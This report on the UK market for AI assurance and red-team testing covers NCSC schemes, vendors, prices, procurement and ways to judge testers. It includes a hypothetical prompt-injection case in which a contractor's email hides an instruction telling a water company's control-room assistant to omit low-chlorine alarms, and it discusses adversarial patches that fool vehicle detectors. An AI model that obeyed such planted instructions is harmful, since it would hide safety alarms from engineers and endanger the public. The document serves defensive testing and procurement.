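A simulation begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers study the organisation's technology, what it exposes to the outside world and who threatens it. They then write an attack plan for that organisation. For example, they might learn from job adverts which control software an electricity company uses, send an engineer a false invoice, and try to move from the engineer's laptop to the control network, stopping before they operate any electrical switches. The company would find out how far they got, when its staff noticed and whether it could have kept the power on.

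Chapman reports that this approach does not rely solely on bought-in threat intelligence or ready-made scenarios. That should make the attack fit the organisation better, and it may save the cost of a separate intelligence company, which CBEST uses. But the operator would lose a second opinion on who its likely enemies are.

For an ordinary penetration test, an operator can use a firm approved under the NCSC's older CHECK scheme. Since November 2024, CHECK testers have qualified under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) through professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council rather than approved exams. The services compare as follows.

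| Service | What the firm does | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| CHECK penetration test | Searches agreed systems for weaknesses | A list of flaws to repair |
| Cyber Resilience Audit | Compares evidence about the organisation with the CAF | Which outcomes it has achieved |
| CyAS | Attacks the organisation as a chosen enemy would | How far an intruder gets, and whether staff detect and stop them |
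| CBEST | Much the same, for financial firms, with separate intelligence and close supervision | The same, plus repairs that supervisors follow up |

Neither Chapman nor ThreatCluster mentions AI systems as a target of CyAS. Testers who imitate a realistic enemy might well attack an AI agent if its permissions offered the easiest way in. But if the false invoice works first, they have no reason to try the agent, and the final report may not mention it. An operator that wants its AI tested should therefore make the AI one of the agreed targets. It must also check for itself whether the firm can attack a model, because approval under CHECK or CyAS mainly concerns the ability to attack organisations and their networks.

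CyAS is still a trial. The NCSC calls it a "minimum viable product", meaning an early version released to learn from. The NCSC will measure demand and refine the method before it moves to a full scheme. If an operator buys a simulation now, the method may change before its next one, which would make the two results harder to compare. There is also little experience yet of how approved firms perform, but the NCSC has checked them against a common standard, an assurance that buyers lack for most other firms.

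NCSC guidance recommends attack simulations mainly for larger organisations, and for infrastructure operators and government bodies that already have security controls and monitoring. A company without monitoring is likely to learn only that nobody noticed the attack, which it could have predicted without a simulation.

### Project Dromos and the future of human testers

AI may soon do much of the routine work in these services. In Project Dromos, the Government Cyber Unit ran two pilots in which AI tools examined 548 source code repositories. Chapman reports 1,352 findings across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository and 75 per department.

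It is not clear what counted as a finding. The government has not published a breakdown by severity or department, and the Cabinet Office referred in October to "potential" vulnerabilities. A tool that scans source code can flag a mistake in code that outsiders can't reach, so some of the 1,352 findings may have posed little danger. At least one was serious because it might have let an outside attacker run malicious code on a government digital service.

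Departments have fixed every finding the government classed as critical, and officials found no evidence that attackers had used any of the flaws. It is unclear how many of the other findings remain unfixed. The October press release mentioned "over a thousand" identified and fixed, which could be the number repaired or a loose reference to the total found.

The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work, focusing on higher-risk systems behind public services and infrastructure. The published figures are good evidence that AI can find many flaws in government software. They do not establish that it finds more than people would, or costs less, and they do not include a comparison with human testers on the same code or the number of false alarms.

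The penetration testing work most exposed to AI is probably the search for known kinds of mistake in code. Somebody still has to check what the AI reports. If an engineer needed two hours to confirm each of the 1,352 findings, checking alone would take about 2,700 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. Repairs would take longer. AI can do some of this work too, but a department may want a person to approve a change to the system that pays benefits.

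Simulated attacks may continue to need people for longer than other tests, because they involve telephone calls, entry to buildings and judgement about when to stop. But the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results suggest that they could be partly automated too. An operator that hires a firm for its experienced testers should ask how much of the work those testers will do themselves rather than leave to software.

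### A water company adds an AI assistant

Suppose a company in England supplies water to 900,000 people and adds an AI assistant to its control room. The assistant uses a language model that the company rents over the internet. It reads alarms, sensor readings, maintenance notes and contractors' emails, writes a summary for each shift, and drafts changes to pump settings. An engineer must approve each change.

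| Part of the system, or event | What applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps, the control network and the assistant's link to them | NIS Regulations | Law |
| The company's security as a whole | CAF, as used by the Drinking Water Inspectorate | Regulator's expectation |
| The assistant's resistance to hostile text | AI code and ETSI standard | Voluntary, unless a contract includes them |
| The firm that supplies the model | The contract, and perhaps the Bill if a regulator designates the firm | Contract now, possibly law later |
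| An attack that cuts off many customers | Report within 72 hours, with a first notice within 24 hours under the Bill | Law, with a change pending |
| An attack that steals network plans but leaves the water running | Probably a report under the Bill, if significant | Not yet law |
| A dangerous draft that the engineer rejects | Possible near-miss reporting | Proposal |

Suppose an attacker controls a contractor's mailbox and sends the control room an email with a hidden instruction for the AI assistant to leave any low-chlorine alarm out of the shift summary. An auditor would check whether the company had considered this risk. A penetration tester would look for flaws in the server that runs the assistant, but the server might have none. A simulated attacker might get into the control network through an engineer's laptop and never use the email.

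Only a test aimed at the assistant would be sure to measure the danger. In a hypothetical test, the tester sends 200 emails with differently worded instructions while a low-chlorine alarm is active, and the assistant omits the alarm 30 times. Engineers who also check the ordinary alarm panel notice 24 of the omissions. The other six, or 3% of the attempts, go unnoticed, and an attacker with access to a contractor's mailbox can make many attempts.

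The simplest repair is to send safety alarms directly from the control system to the engineers, so that the assistant cannot hide them. The company should then retest the assistant with new wording and try to make it draft a harmful pump setting that looks reasonable to a tired engineer. It should do all this before the assistant goes live, as the code requires for testing in general. A later CyAS exercise could give the testers control of the contractor's mailbox at the start and check whether they can reach the pumps from there.

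## Who sells these services, and on what terms?

The water company and the army unit in the invented examples would probably buy from different firms. A small specialist could test the water company's assistant by attacking it over the internet. Testing whether a printed patch hides lorries from a drone requires land, vehicles and permission to fly, which large defence contractors already have. Cyber security firms and consultancies sell to both kinds of customer, and some now offer AI testing too.

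### Advai, from research money to public contracts

Advai has the fullest public history of the British specialists. DASA began funding it in 2020 to develop ways of attacking and defending computer vision and language software. In the early projects, Advai looked for changes that confuse a model but people do not notice. It then worked with Dstl on printed patches, and by April 2025 it was finishing a second phase of that work. One aim was to make the patches resemble ordinary patterns, since a garish pattern on a roof might fool the software but attract a soldier's attention.

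Large language models then led Advai to sell to commercial customers as well. The firm says its work on robustness carried over to these models. DASA lists benchmarking, live monitoring, automated stress tests and protection against leaks of private information among Advai's tools and achievements, but does not name a commercial customer.

This account comes from the body that chose and paid for Advai, so it is partly promotion. DASA calls the firm "a UK leader in military and commercial AI safety" without comparing it with any other, and does not say how much it spent. Advai's chief executive also uses the case study to argue that companies like his need continued government support. The case study is good evidence that the funding and the Dstl project existed, but much weaker evidence that the products work.

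In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, chose Advai from 14 bidders to support a service that helps firms prepare AI for live use. The FCA's procurement notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), puts the contract at £280,560 before VAT for nine months, with one possible extension of three months. The contract was due to end by 17 September 2026. It was for advice on how to evaluate AI, which may include attacking it but covers much else.

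Advai's next award came from the Ministry of Defence, whose notice *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) announced contracts worth £17.5 million in five lots, after 49 tenders. Advai won the data science lot, and Deloitte, the accountancy and consulting firm, won the AI assurance lot. It is not clear whether Advai also bid for the assurance lot. The notice gives only a combined value for the five lots, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is for assurance.

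The same notice lists price as the only criterion for choosing the winners, which would be a worrying way to buy expert judgement. That entry may be a mistake, because the notice also has what looks like a placeholder where the number of an earlier notice should be.

### Mindgard, Conscium and Resaro

Mindgard, which Lancaster University researchers founded in 2022, sells an automated platform that customers run against their own AI. Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd* says the platform tries hundreds of attack scenarios and works on language, image and audio models. Customers can connect it to the software they use to build and update AI, so that testing continues as the system changes.

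Investors put $4 million into Mindgard in 2023 and another $30 million (£22.2 million) in August 2026. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* names Album VC as the lead investor and lists customers in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming, digital services, semiconductors and healthcare. It does not mention the armed forces or any power, water or transport company.

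SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026) links demand for Mindgard's product to a rise in serious vulnerabilities. Mindgard (2026) claims to have found more than 150 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in popular AI applications, including OpenAI and Google products and the coding tool Cursor. Buyers can at least look up public disclosures, so these are better evidence than a customer's praise. They are more relevant to the water company's assistant than to the army unit's vehicle detector. The $30M funding round reflects what investors expect Mindgard to sell, but it is weak evidence of how good its tests are.

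Conscium tests AI agents. Its pilot for the government is the closest thing it has to official confirmation, but has yet to produce public results. In March, Exponential-e (2026), an established British IT services company, announced that it and Conscium would offer agent assurance to public and private organisations, with Exponential-e providing the infrastructure and Conscium the testing. Such a partnership can spare a start-up from building its own sales force and secure hosting, though the announcement is marketing material for both firms.

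Conscium is counting on its customers to run large numbers of AI agents. Startups Magazine's *Conscium launches AI agent verification platform* cites the advertising group WPP, which has built close to 30,000, and forecasts many billions across all industries by the end of the decade. Few of those agents will control a pump or brief a commander, so an operator of essential services will want to know how many of Conscium's tests concern agents like its own.

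Resaro has headquarters in Singapore and Germany. Among other services, it tests deepfake detectors, the software that flags faked images, video or speech. Cap Vista, the investment arm of Singapore's defence technology agency, reports in *Tech Highlights* that Resaro generates fakes to suit a particular situation so that defence users can measure how many a detector catches. An intelligence analyst might depend on such a detector to check a video of a general announcing a surrender.

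Resaro's best-documented relationship is with HTX, a Singapore government agency that develops technology for public safety. Resaro (2026) says the two have worked together since 2022 and signed a broader agreement on 29 April 2026. Resaro describes itself as independent and "trusted by defence and security agencies". IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, uses very similar wording in its directory, so the entry probably repeats Resaro's own description. No British defence or infrastructure contract for Resaro appears to be public.

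### Cyber security firms

Bridewell markets itself most directly to infrastructure operators. Its *AI Red Teaming* offers tests with a set objective, in which testers combine several weaknesses and try to exploit the people who work with the AI. The firm first studies likely attackers and agrees the rules. It then attacks for a fixed period, watching how the system and the organisation respond, and afterwards briefs technical staff and executives. This would suit the water company, whose main concern is whether its engineers notice when the assistant leaves out an alarm.

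The page also includes praise from a utility company's security architect and from a water company whose security Bridewell checked against the Cyber Assessment Framework. This suggests that Bridewell knows the sector, but neither customer describes a test of its AI. Bridewell says it holds more NCSC-assured services than any other cyber security provider. The NCSC can confirm which approvals a firm holds, but those approvals do not show that the firm can attack a model.

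NCC Group, which is larger, completed the sale of Escode to funds managed by the investment firm TDR Capital on 29 May 2026 (NCC Group, 2026). Escode holds copies of software in escrow so that customers can recover it if a supplier fails. A buyer who wanted both security testing and escrow, which CSIS proposes for the MOD's AI, would now need two companies.

The rest of NCC Group had also been for sale. On 11 June the company ended a review of its options and decided to stay on the stock exchange, and it was no longer in talks with a buyer, according to its *Conclusion of the Cyber Strategic Review* (2026). A change of owner can matter to a defence customer because the new owner may be foreign or may own a company that the firm tests.

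NCC Group's *CYBERUK AI announcement* (2026) is a statement by the chief executive about how AI is increasing the risk of cyber attacks. It does not describe a service for attacking a customer's AI. An operator considering NCC Group should ask for a sample report on a system like its own, because the firm's reputation in conventional security does not show whether it can do this newer work.

### Defence contractors, test ranges and consultancies

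QinetiQ runs testing and evaluation at 16 MOD sites under a long-term agreement. Karner and colleagues cite a May 2025 MOD announcement that values a QinetiQ testing contract at £1.5 billion. They also credit the arrangement with Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft working with an autonomous one. This confirms that QinetiQ can run large physical trials, including of autonomous systems. It doesn't show how much of the money is spent on AI or whether the testing includes attempts to fool AI systems.

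*Simmons Sitrep* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons' monthly bulletin, reported two other big defence contracts in January, both for the Typhoon fighter and neither for AI assurance. Leonardo UK, BAE Systems and Parker Meggitt will make radars for £453 million, and QinetiQ will provide engineering support for £205 million. Bartlett, who argued for attacking AI as an enemy would, worked on cyber security at Leonardo, but his article is not a record of what the company has sold.

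ADS's *Applied Intuition UK to lead consortium advancing swarming capabilities* (2026), a company announcement on a trade body's website, says Dstl awarded Applied Intuition UK, a newer entrant, the first phase of a programme called Software Defined Swarms. The consortium will provide simulations and live flight trials in which the MOD can test and refine the behaviour of drone swarms. Much of that is development work, but the same facilities could also show how a swarm copes when someone jams or misleads a few of its drones, if Dstl asks for that.

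Capgemini, another large consultancy, was also among the five winners of the MOD's £17.5 million contracts. These contracts pay for "client-side" support, which means helping the Defence AI Centre as a customer of AI. Consultancies can supply many security-cleared staff quickly and know how to write the documents that JSP 936 requires. They may need a specialist to design the attacks, in which case the operator should find out who the specialist is before signing.

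### The forms of sale

Sellers package this work in at least six ways, and many contracts combine several.

| Form of sale | What the customer gets | Public example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Tools that its own staff can run | Advai's platform | The customer tests often and has specialists |
| One-off test | An attack over an agreed period, and a report | Bridewell's AI red teaming | A system is about to enter service |
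| Continuous testing | Automated attacks, repeated as the system changes | Mindgard's platform | The model or its instructions change often |
| Embedded staff | Specialists who work beside the customer's own | Advai's secondments | The customer wants to build up its skills |
| Research contract | A new method or new evidence | Advai's patches for Dstl | No standard test exists yet |
| Long-term range agreement | Sites, equipment and staff for years | QinetiQ's work for the MOD | Live trials need aircraft, vehicles or weapons |

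Customers who license a testing tool take on much of the work themselves, including connecting the system to the tool, choosing the attacker's budget and judging what the failures mean. Automated attacks tend to repeat methods the supplier already has, whereas a human tester may think of a new one. Continuous testing has the same limitation, though it will catch an update that reopens an old vulnerability.

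Embedded specialists can see more of how the operator works and can teach its staff, but they lose some independence. A research contract carries the risk that the method may not work. The customer also needs to settle who owns the result. Dstl might want to use a new adversarial patch against other suppliers' detectors, while the firm that designed it might want to sell it elsewhere.

Range agreements are long because nobody would maintain an airfield and its radars for one test. Their length makes the price of a single trial hard to see and gives the customer little chance to switch supplier for years. The army unit could ask a specialist to design the patches and the range operator to fly the drone, but the contract should specify which of them is responsible for the result.

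### What a year's use costs

Advai's platform has the clearest public price. It is listed on G-Cloud 14, a government catalogue of cloud services, at £30,000 per licence per month, or £360,000 a year, with no free trial. Advai charges extra for support by email or online ticket, for visits to the customer's site, and for removing the platform from the customer's computers when the contract ends. The listing was written before an audit planned for May 2024, so the price is more than two years old and a buyer should ask for a new quotation.

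Suppose the water company buys one licence at that price and spends £30,000 on support and £40,000 on half an engineer's time for the work. The total for the year is £430,000. Suppose also that an outside firm would charge £50,000 for each one-off test of the assistant. All these figures are invented except the licence price.

If the company's supplier updates the model every month, twelve outside tests would cost £600,000, more than the licence. An operator whose system changes twice a year would pay only £100,000 for outside tests. The comparison also depends on the licence terms, so the company should ask whether one licence covers several systems and whether it can subscribe only for the months when it needs the tool.

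Advice costs similar amounts. The FCA contract costs about £31,000 a month over nine months, or £23,000 if the sum also covers the three-month extension. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's listing of public contracts, records an award of £180,000 for just under eight months' advice to Dstl and the Defence AI Centre, or about £23,000 a month. The work supports an "AI Passport", a common set of standards for fitting AI into British and allied military equipment. Public bodies agreed to pay these prices for small amounts of expert help, but the prices don't measure how much risk that help removes.

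The other terms in Advai's listing also matter to a defence or infrastructure buyer:

- The platform can run on the customer's own premises, and Advai keeps the data it holds in the UK.
- Some staff have security clearance up to Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to top secret material.
- Advai had a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, a government-backed check of basic security. It had not yet obtained ISO 27001, a more demanding international standard for managing information security.
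- Telephone support runs from 9am to 5pm on weekdays, which may not suit a control room that works all night.
- Advai releases small updates every two weeks.

The last of these affects the test results. If the detector's score falls between March and June, the cause could be a change in the detector or a better attack in the new version of the tool. The customer should record which version it used, and keep a copy of the old attacks to run again.

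Advai told buyers in the same listing that it knew of no market equivalents for stress testing and red teaming AI, but Mindgard was already selling an automated platform to do this. So an operator has some room to compare offers and negotiate, although the two products may suit different systems.

### How a small firm gets in

Small firms often start with public research money, as Advai did with DASA. In 2023, Mindgard completed CyberASAP, a government-funded programme that helps university researchers turn security ideas into companies. The UK government planned to open an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in spring 2026 for new ways to assure highly capable AI. Another £10.5 million pays for a Centre for AI Measurement over four years from April 2026. According to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*, the centre's work includes helping industry develop and check assurance products.

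None of this money is reserved for adversarial testing. UK Defence Innovation, the MOD unit that brings new technology to the front line, has a much larger budget of £400 million a year, but testing firms compete for it with makers of drones, sensors and other products.

The government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund also gives specialists that impress it an introduction to national security customers who would otherwise be hard to reach. It developed the AI Model Arena with Advai and is backing Conscium's pilot. Private investors can provide more money, though the amounts vary widely. Silverman reports in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that an Imperial College spinout with software for checking and strengthening AI models raised £4.15 million, less than a fifth of Mindgard's latest round.

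A firm usually needs a place on a framework, such as G-Cloud, to sell at scale. A framework is an agreement that sets terms in advance for a group of approved suppliers. A place on one makes it easier for government departments to buy from the firm, but the firm still has to find a department that wants its service, and many listed suppliers never do.

The MOD has opened newer procurement routes. Its £180 million Defence and Security Open Framework runs until January 2029, and the ministry considers it suitable for small and medium-sized companies (Ministry of Defence, 2026). CSIS describes another open framework, worth £900 million, whose 26 suppliers can provide AI decision support to the army's ASGARD programme. Half of them are small or medium-sized British companies. These values are the most the MOD expects to spend through the frameworks, and individual suppliers may receive nothing.

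CSIS also reports that a fast lane for buying software and AI opened in April 2026, and that purchases through it should take three months. The earlier average it cites for comparison, 6.5 years, covered contracts worth more than £20 million, so small software purchases may already have been quicker. The £17.5 million competition took 11 weeks from tender launch to award, months before the fast lane opened.

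Most of these routes are for buying AI rather than testing it, so a testing firm may have to work as a subcontractor to the company whose system it is testing, which makes it awkward to report poor results. CSIS proposes that the MOD create a separate route for buying system tests, model validation and monitoring from accredited firms. The army unit could then hire a tester without going through the detector's supplier.

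### What keeps small firms out

An MOD customer may be unable to show a firm its secret drone footage until the firm's staff and premises have security clearance, but the firm usually cannot get clearance without a government body or existing contractor to sponsor it. Karner and colleagues found that some organisations need to use List X contractors, which are companies approved to hold secret material on their own premises. This reduces their choice of suppliers.

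Secrecy also makes it hard to advertise the work. One police interviewee told Karner and colleagues that forces could not describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they went back to the same handful of vetted companies. A new firm may never hear about the work. Testing firms often lack access to training data or details of how the customer will use the AI, so they build products for the systems they can see, such as public chatbots. Interviewees complained that suppliers concentrated on the most advanced models when the public bodies also needed help with many other models.

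A short pilot can be worse for a small company than a refusal. Suppose a firm has six staff and costs £45,000 a month to run. A contract like the one for the AI Passport, at about £23,000 a month, would cover about half the firm's costs for eight months. If the customer then takes another six months to decide whether to continue, the firm has to find £270,000 or lose the people who did the work. A large consultancy can move its staff to another client in the meantime.

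Intellectual property adds to the risk. A start-up may have to turn down a project if it cannot keep the rights to the tool it develops, because investors value the company largely for that tool. The government reasonably objects to paying for a method to be developed and then paying again to use it. One compromise is for the firm to keep the general method and the government to own the attacks on its systems.

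Large suppliers start with an advantage. CSIS says the MOD's ten largest suppliers receive 39% of its procurement budget. That share does not prove that they shut specialists out, because ships and aircraft cost far more than software and large contractors can hire specialists as subcontractors. But a specialist hired this way depends on the contractor to pass on a share of the money and the credit.

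Government policy may now favour British firms. A March 2026 directive instructs departments to prioritise UK suppliers of AI, which CSIS links to worries about dependence on foreign companies. It is unclear how strictly departments will apply this to assurance. Mindgard, for example, was founded in Britain but also works from Boston. A rule based on a firm's registered address would not establish who controls the firm or where its data goes.

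### How big is the market?

The usual figures for the UK's AI assurance market are 524 firms and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what a business produces minus the goods and services it buys in, so it differs from sales. The government commissioned the estimate from Frontier Economics, and *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* describes the consultancy's task as measuring the market and judging how it might grow.

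DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) breaks the 524 firms into four groups:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, such as consultancies | 182 |
| Companies that assure AI they use themselves | 33 |

Specialists account for about £0.36 billion of the total. The other £0.65 billion comes from companies for which assurance is only part of the business, so the total depends heavily on how much of their work is counted as assurance. It can include AI developers that test their own products before release but don't sell testing. According to the government's later roadmap, the same research found only 161 assurance firms based in the UK, so many of the 524 are presumably foreign companies that sell in the UK.

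DSIT says the number of specialist assurance firms rose from 17 in a 2023 study to 84. Some of that growth is probably real, but the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, and its search for assurance firms may have been less thorough.

DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion in 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, at about 18% a year. The roadmap gives £18.8 billion for the same year if the country removes the barriers to widespread use of AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The higher figure tends to be the one repeated, for example by the trade body techUK in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. It describes what might happen if those barriers were removed and is not a sales forecast.

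Karner and colleagues quote a model that puts the global market for AI assurance technology at $276 billion by 2030. That is more than ten times the higher British forecast, which is for five years later, but the two use different definitions, so they cannot be used to work out Britain's share.

None of these figures separates out adversarial testing for defence or infrastructure. They also include bias checks, staff training and advice on company procedures, and they may leave out secret contracts. DSIT found that the specialists' main customers were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and that only 35% of the businesses it surveyed were familiar with red teaming. QinetiQ's £1.5 billion contract is larger than the estimated market, but it runs for several years and mostly pays for trials of conventional equipment.

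Adding up public contracts would give a firmer figure, but still not the right one. The FCA bought advice on evaluation, Dstl and the Defence AI Centre bought advice on standards, and the MOD bought "AI assurance" in a lot whose value it did not publish. None of these notices lists an attack on an AI system as the service being bought.

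## How can a buyer tell whether an assurance provider is any good?

Before signing a contract, an army unit or water company can check a testing firm's price, security clearances and past customers. None of these shows whether the firm would find a weakness that an enemy could find. Public bodies admit that they struggle to judge this, according to a January 2026 study by Karner and colleagues, most of whom work at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security.

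### Why officials want outside testers but hesitate to use them

Interviewees gave reasons for wanting outside testers besides the shortage of staff and money in many organisations. Some complained that AI suppliers were assessing their own products. Others thought outside firms would cost less than permanent test facilities, at least in the short term. Competing firms might also bring different methods that officials could learn from.

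Officials' doubts were largely about trust. Assurance providers have no recognised certificate, so officials could not easily tell which firms were good. Many were also unsure which kind of assurance they needed, because people used the word for anything from a narrow technical test to a whole compliance process. Vetting a new company takes time, so organisations often adapted their own procedures instead. Some officials worried about where outside firms would hold government data, and one said that an assurance process entirely "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy. Some people were also complacent, assuming that any AI the government buys must already have passed an assurance process.

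The organisations that most need outside AI testers are probably the least able to judge them. The intelligence agencies are better placed than the armed forces to judge an outside tool because they test AI themselves. GCHQ has released Bailo, its software for storing models and their documents, for anyone to use. Reviewers assess each model's record twice, once on technical grounds and once against policy. The armed forces have long experience of testing dangerous equipment, but they are much larger, govern AI in a more fragmented way, and are short of AI specialists and secure computers.

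The study's evidence comes from 15 interviews and a review of published documents. The footnotes also cite two focus groups, one with public bodies and one with industry, both held on 15 September 2025. Research on this scale is good for discovering that a problem exists. If one in five officials has a particular complaint, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen officials has it.

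The interview study is much worse at measuring how common the complaint is. If five of the 15 interviewees raised it, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Even that range is too narrow, because Karner and colleagues chose interviewees for their roles rather than at random. The interviewees worked in defence, intelligence and policing, so the findings may not hold for water or electricity companies.

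### What a clean report means

When a tester finds nothing serious, the system may be sound or the test may have been weak. The two reports can look identical.

Suppose 100 vehicle detectors need testing and 50 of them have a serious weakness. A strong tester finds the weakness in 90% of those 50, and a weak tester finds it in 20%. Neither reports a weakness where there is none.

| | Strong tester | Weak tester |
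|---|---|---|
| Faulty detectors caught | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Clean reports issued | 55 | 90 |
| Clean reports that are wrong | 5 (9%) | 40 (44%) |

After a clean report from the strong tester, the chance of a serious weakness falls from 50% to 9%. After a clean report from the weak tester, it falls only to 44%, so the buyer has learned very little. The weak tester also issues many more clean reports, which makes it attractive to a supplier who needs one to win a contract. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, a firm that spends money on better attacks will struggle to earn it back.

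A long list of faults does not prove skill either, because a tester can fill a report with trivial ones.

### Ways to test the testers

The army unit can use a result it already has to test a second firm. The first firm designed a patch that cut the retrained detector's success to 52% of vehicles. The unit could give the second firm the same detector and the same limits on the attack, without revealing this result. If the detector still finds 80% of vehicles carrying the second firm's best patch, that firm's attack is weaker. If it finds only 40%, the first firm missed a stronger attack. The unit should then rely on the 40% figure rather than an average of the two results, because an enemy would use the more effective patch.

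A buyer that knows of no weaknesses in its system can plant some in a copy to test the provider. An engineer could train a copy of the detector to miss lorries with white cabs, or the water company could give a copy of its assistant a permission it should not have. Jung and Szyller's deliberately mislabelled training pictures work on the same principle. If a tester finds seven of ten planted flaws, its true detection rate is probably between 35% and 93%. A test with ten flaws can therefore identify a very poor tester but cannot rank two decent ones. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and somebody has to make sure the sabotaged copy never goes into service.

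If two teams test the same system separately, the buyer can estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the water company's assistant, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain.

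This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the number of flaws remaining too low, especially if both teams use the same software. Hiring two teams also roughly doubles the bill.

It costs less for the tester to disclose how much work it did. Any useful report records what access the testers had and which attempts failed, and it can also state how many days they worked. A report of no flaws after two days without access to the model is much weaker evidence than the same result after 30 days with full access. However, time spent doesn't guarantee skill, because a poor tester can use 30 days badly.

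A tester's access depends on the developer. The UK government lists what a tester may need, from management documents to training data and the model's internal parameters. Developers often withhold some of this because they want to protect trade secrets or fear exposing their systems. One remedy is a secure enclave, a closed computing environment where testers can examine a model without taking a copy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

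The buyer also needs to know whether a result applies to its own case. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) points out that organisations may use the same system with different data, working practices and human oversight. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) introduces a paper by the trade body techUK that recommends evidence suppliers can reuse with several customers. Given the differences between organisations, such evidence might save a small water company a good deal of money, but only if the report is detailed enough to show how far the test resembled the company's own control room.

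Finally, a buyer can compare each report with how the system performs later. A bank can do this within weeks, because customers complain about fraud that its model missed. The army unit can do it on an exercise, when it knows the location of every lorry. If the tester reported that the detector spots 93% of ordinary vehicles in clear daylight, but it spots only 330 of 400 (about 83%) on the exercise, the test was too easy or the conditions were different.

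Attacks are harder to compare with test reports because they are rare, and an operator who acts on a report may prevent the failure it predicted. An insurer could learn faster by comparing many operators' insurance claims with their earlier test reports. According to techUK, insurers already consider assurance when deciding on cover.

### Does anyone in Britain do this?

Neither Karner and colleagues nor the government's roadmap describes a British customer that plants flaws, has two teams test the same AI system or checks old reports against later failures. Some customers may do so privately, and those running secret programmes would have good reason not to disclose it.

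One official told Karner and colleagues about an ambition that comes close to this. The government would set the criteria, contractors would test the system against them, and the government would then run a second test or hire another firm to do so.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, may eventually help as well. In September 2026 its new Centre for AI Measurement asked for evidence on AI testing to help it decide which problems to tackle first. If the centre measured how many known flaws each testing tool finds, buyers would not have to do so themselves, though they would still have to judge the people using the tool.

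Karner and colleagues suggest independent research into what assurance firms offer, including feedback from their customers. Customers can report whether a firm was punctual and clear, but they usually cannot know what it missed. Karner and colleagues also suggest comparing war games played with and without AI assurance, which would come closer to measuring the benefit. The opposing side would need to attack the AI, or buyers would learn little about adversarial testing from the comparison.

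### Who pays the tester?

A developer that pays for a test of its own product can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes the result. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors answer to a regulator and to established professional rules, which AI testers do not yet have. The risk of losing its reputation for passing bad systems is a weak restraint on a tester, because an enemy who finds a missed weakness will keep quiet about it. The operator can reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the tester itself and receiving the full report directly, even if the developer pays.

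Firms such as Advai, which sell both tests and protection, have a different incentive because they gain from finding faults. This may suit the customer at the first test. The problem comes at the retest, when the firm has to judge its own remedy. Such a firm can fairly argue that the people who designed an attack understand best how to stop it. That is a good reason to buy the remedy from them, but somebody else should check that it works.

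Public bodies have conflicts of interest as well. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, for example, backs testing firms and introduces them to government customers. Officials who chose a firm have a reason to call it a success, and a project team that wants its detector in service has a reason to welcome a favourable report. There was still a case for public funding, because private investors had little reason to pay for research into hiding vehicles from military software. The state also suffers if a test is wrong, but troops bear most of that harm, and the official who accepted the report may have changed jobs by the time it occurs.

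NPL could also face a conflict of interest, because it has tested facial recognition for the police and may end up checking the tools of firms that want similar work. The government gave it the contract for the Centre for AI Measurement without a competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative, according to a notice on Find a Tender. The notice records that officials assessed conflicts of interest but does not give their findings.

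Formal rules on independence have begun to appear for firms that certify how a company manages its AI. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes a standard that covers independence and confidentiality. A firm that designs adversarial patches would not need to follow it.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government admitted that the quality of assurance services was unclear. Some AI assurance certificates existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. That figure covers tools for managing AI in general and does not measure how well firms test AI systems by attacking them.

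Officials considered three ways to raise quality.

| Option | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | The tester has the right skills | Nobody has agreed what those skills are |
| Certify methods | A procedure, such as a bias audit, follows a standard | Good practice is still changing |
| Accredit firms | The firm is competent, impartial and consistent | There are few standards to judge it against |

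The government chose to start with people because it thought the market too young for the other two. Certifying a method can be slow and expensive. A 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, found that certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms had opted out because of the cost. A certified method also stays fixed while attackers develop new techniques. Assurance firms often combine several methods for each customer, which would make it hard to decide what to certify.

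The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for cyber security professionals, was a British model for certifying people who work in AI assurance, but the government considered it premature to set up a regulated profession. It first wanted a code of ethics, an agreed list of skills and a map of the information that testers need. AI auditing would probably be the first specialism to get a certificate.

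That order makes sense for the market, since auditing is more mature than most other assurance work, but it helps the army unit less. Research for the roadmap found that auditors need to understand law, ethics, the customer's industry and the effects of AI on society. Someone could understand all of these very well and still be unable to design a patch. A certificate would help the unit choose a tester only if candidates had to break a realistic system to earn it.

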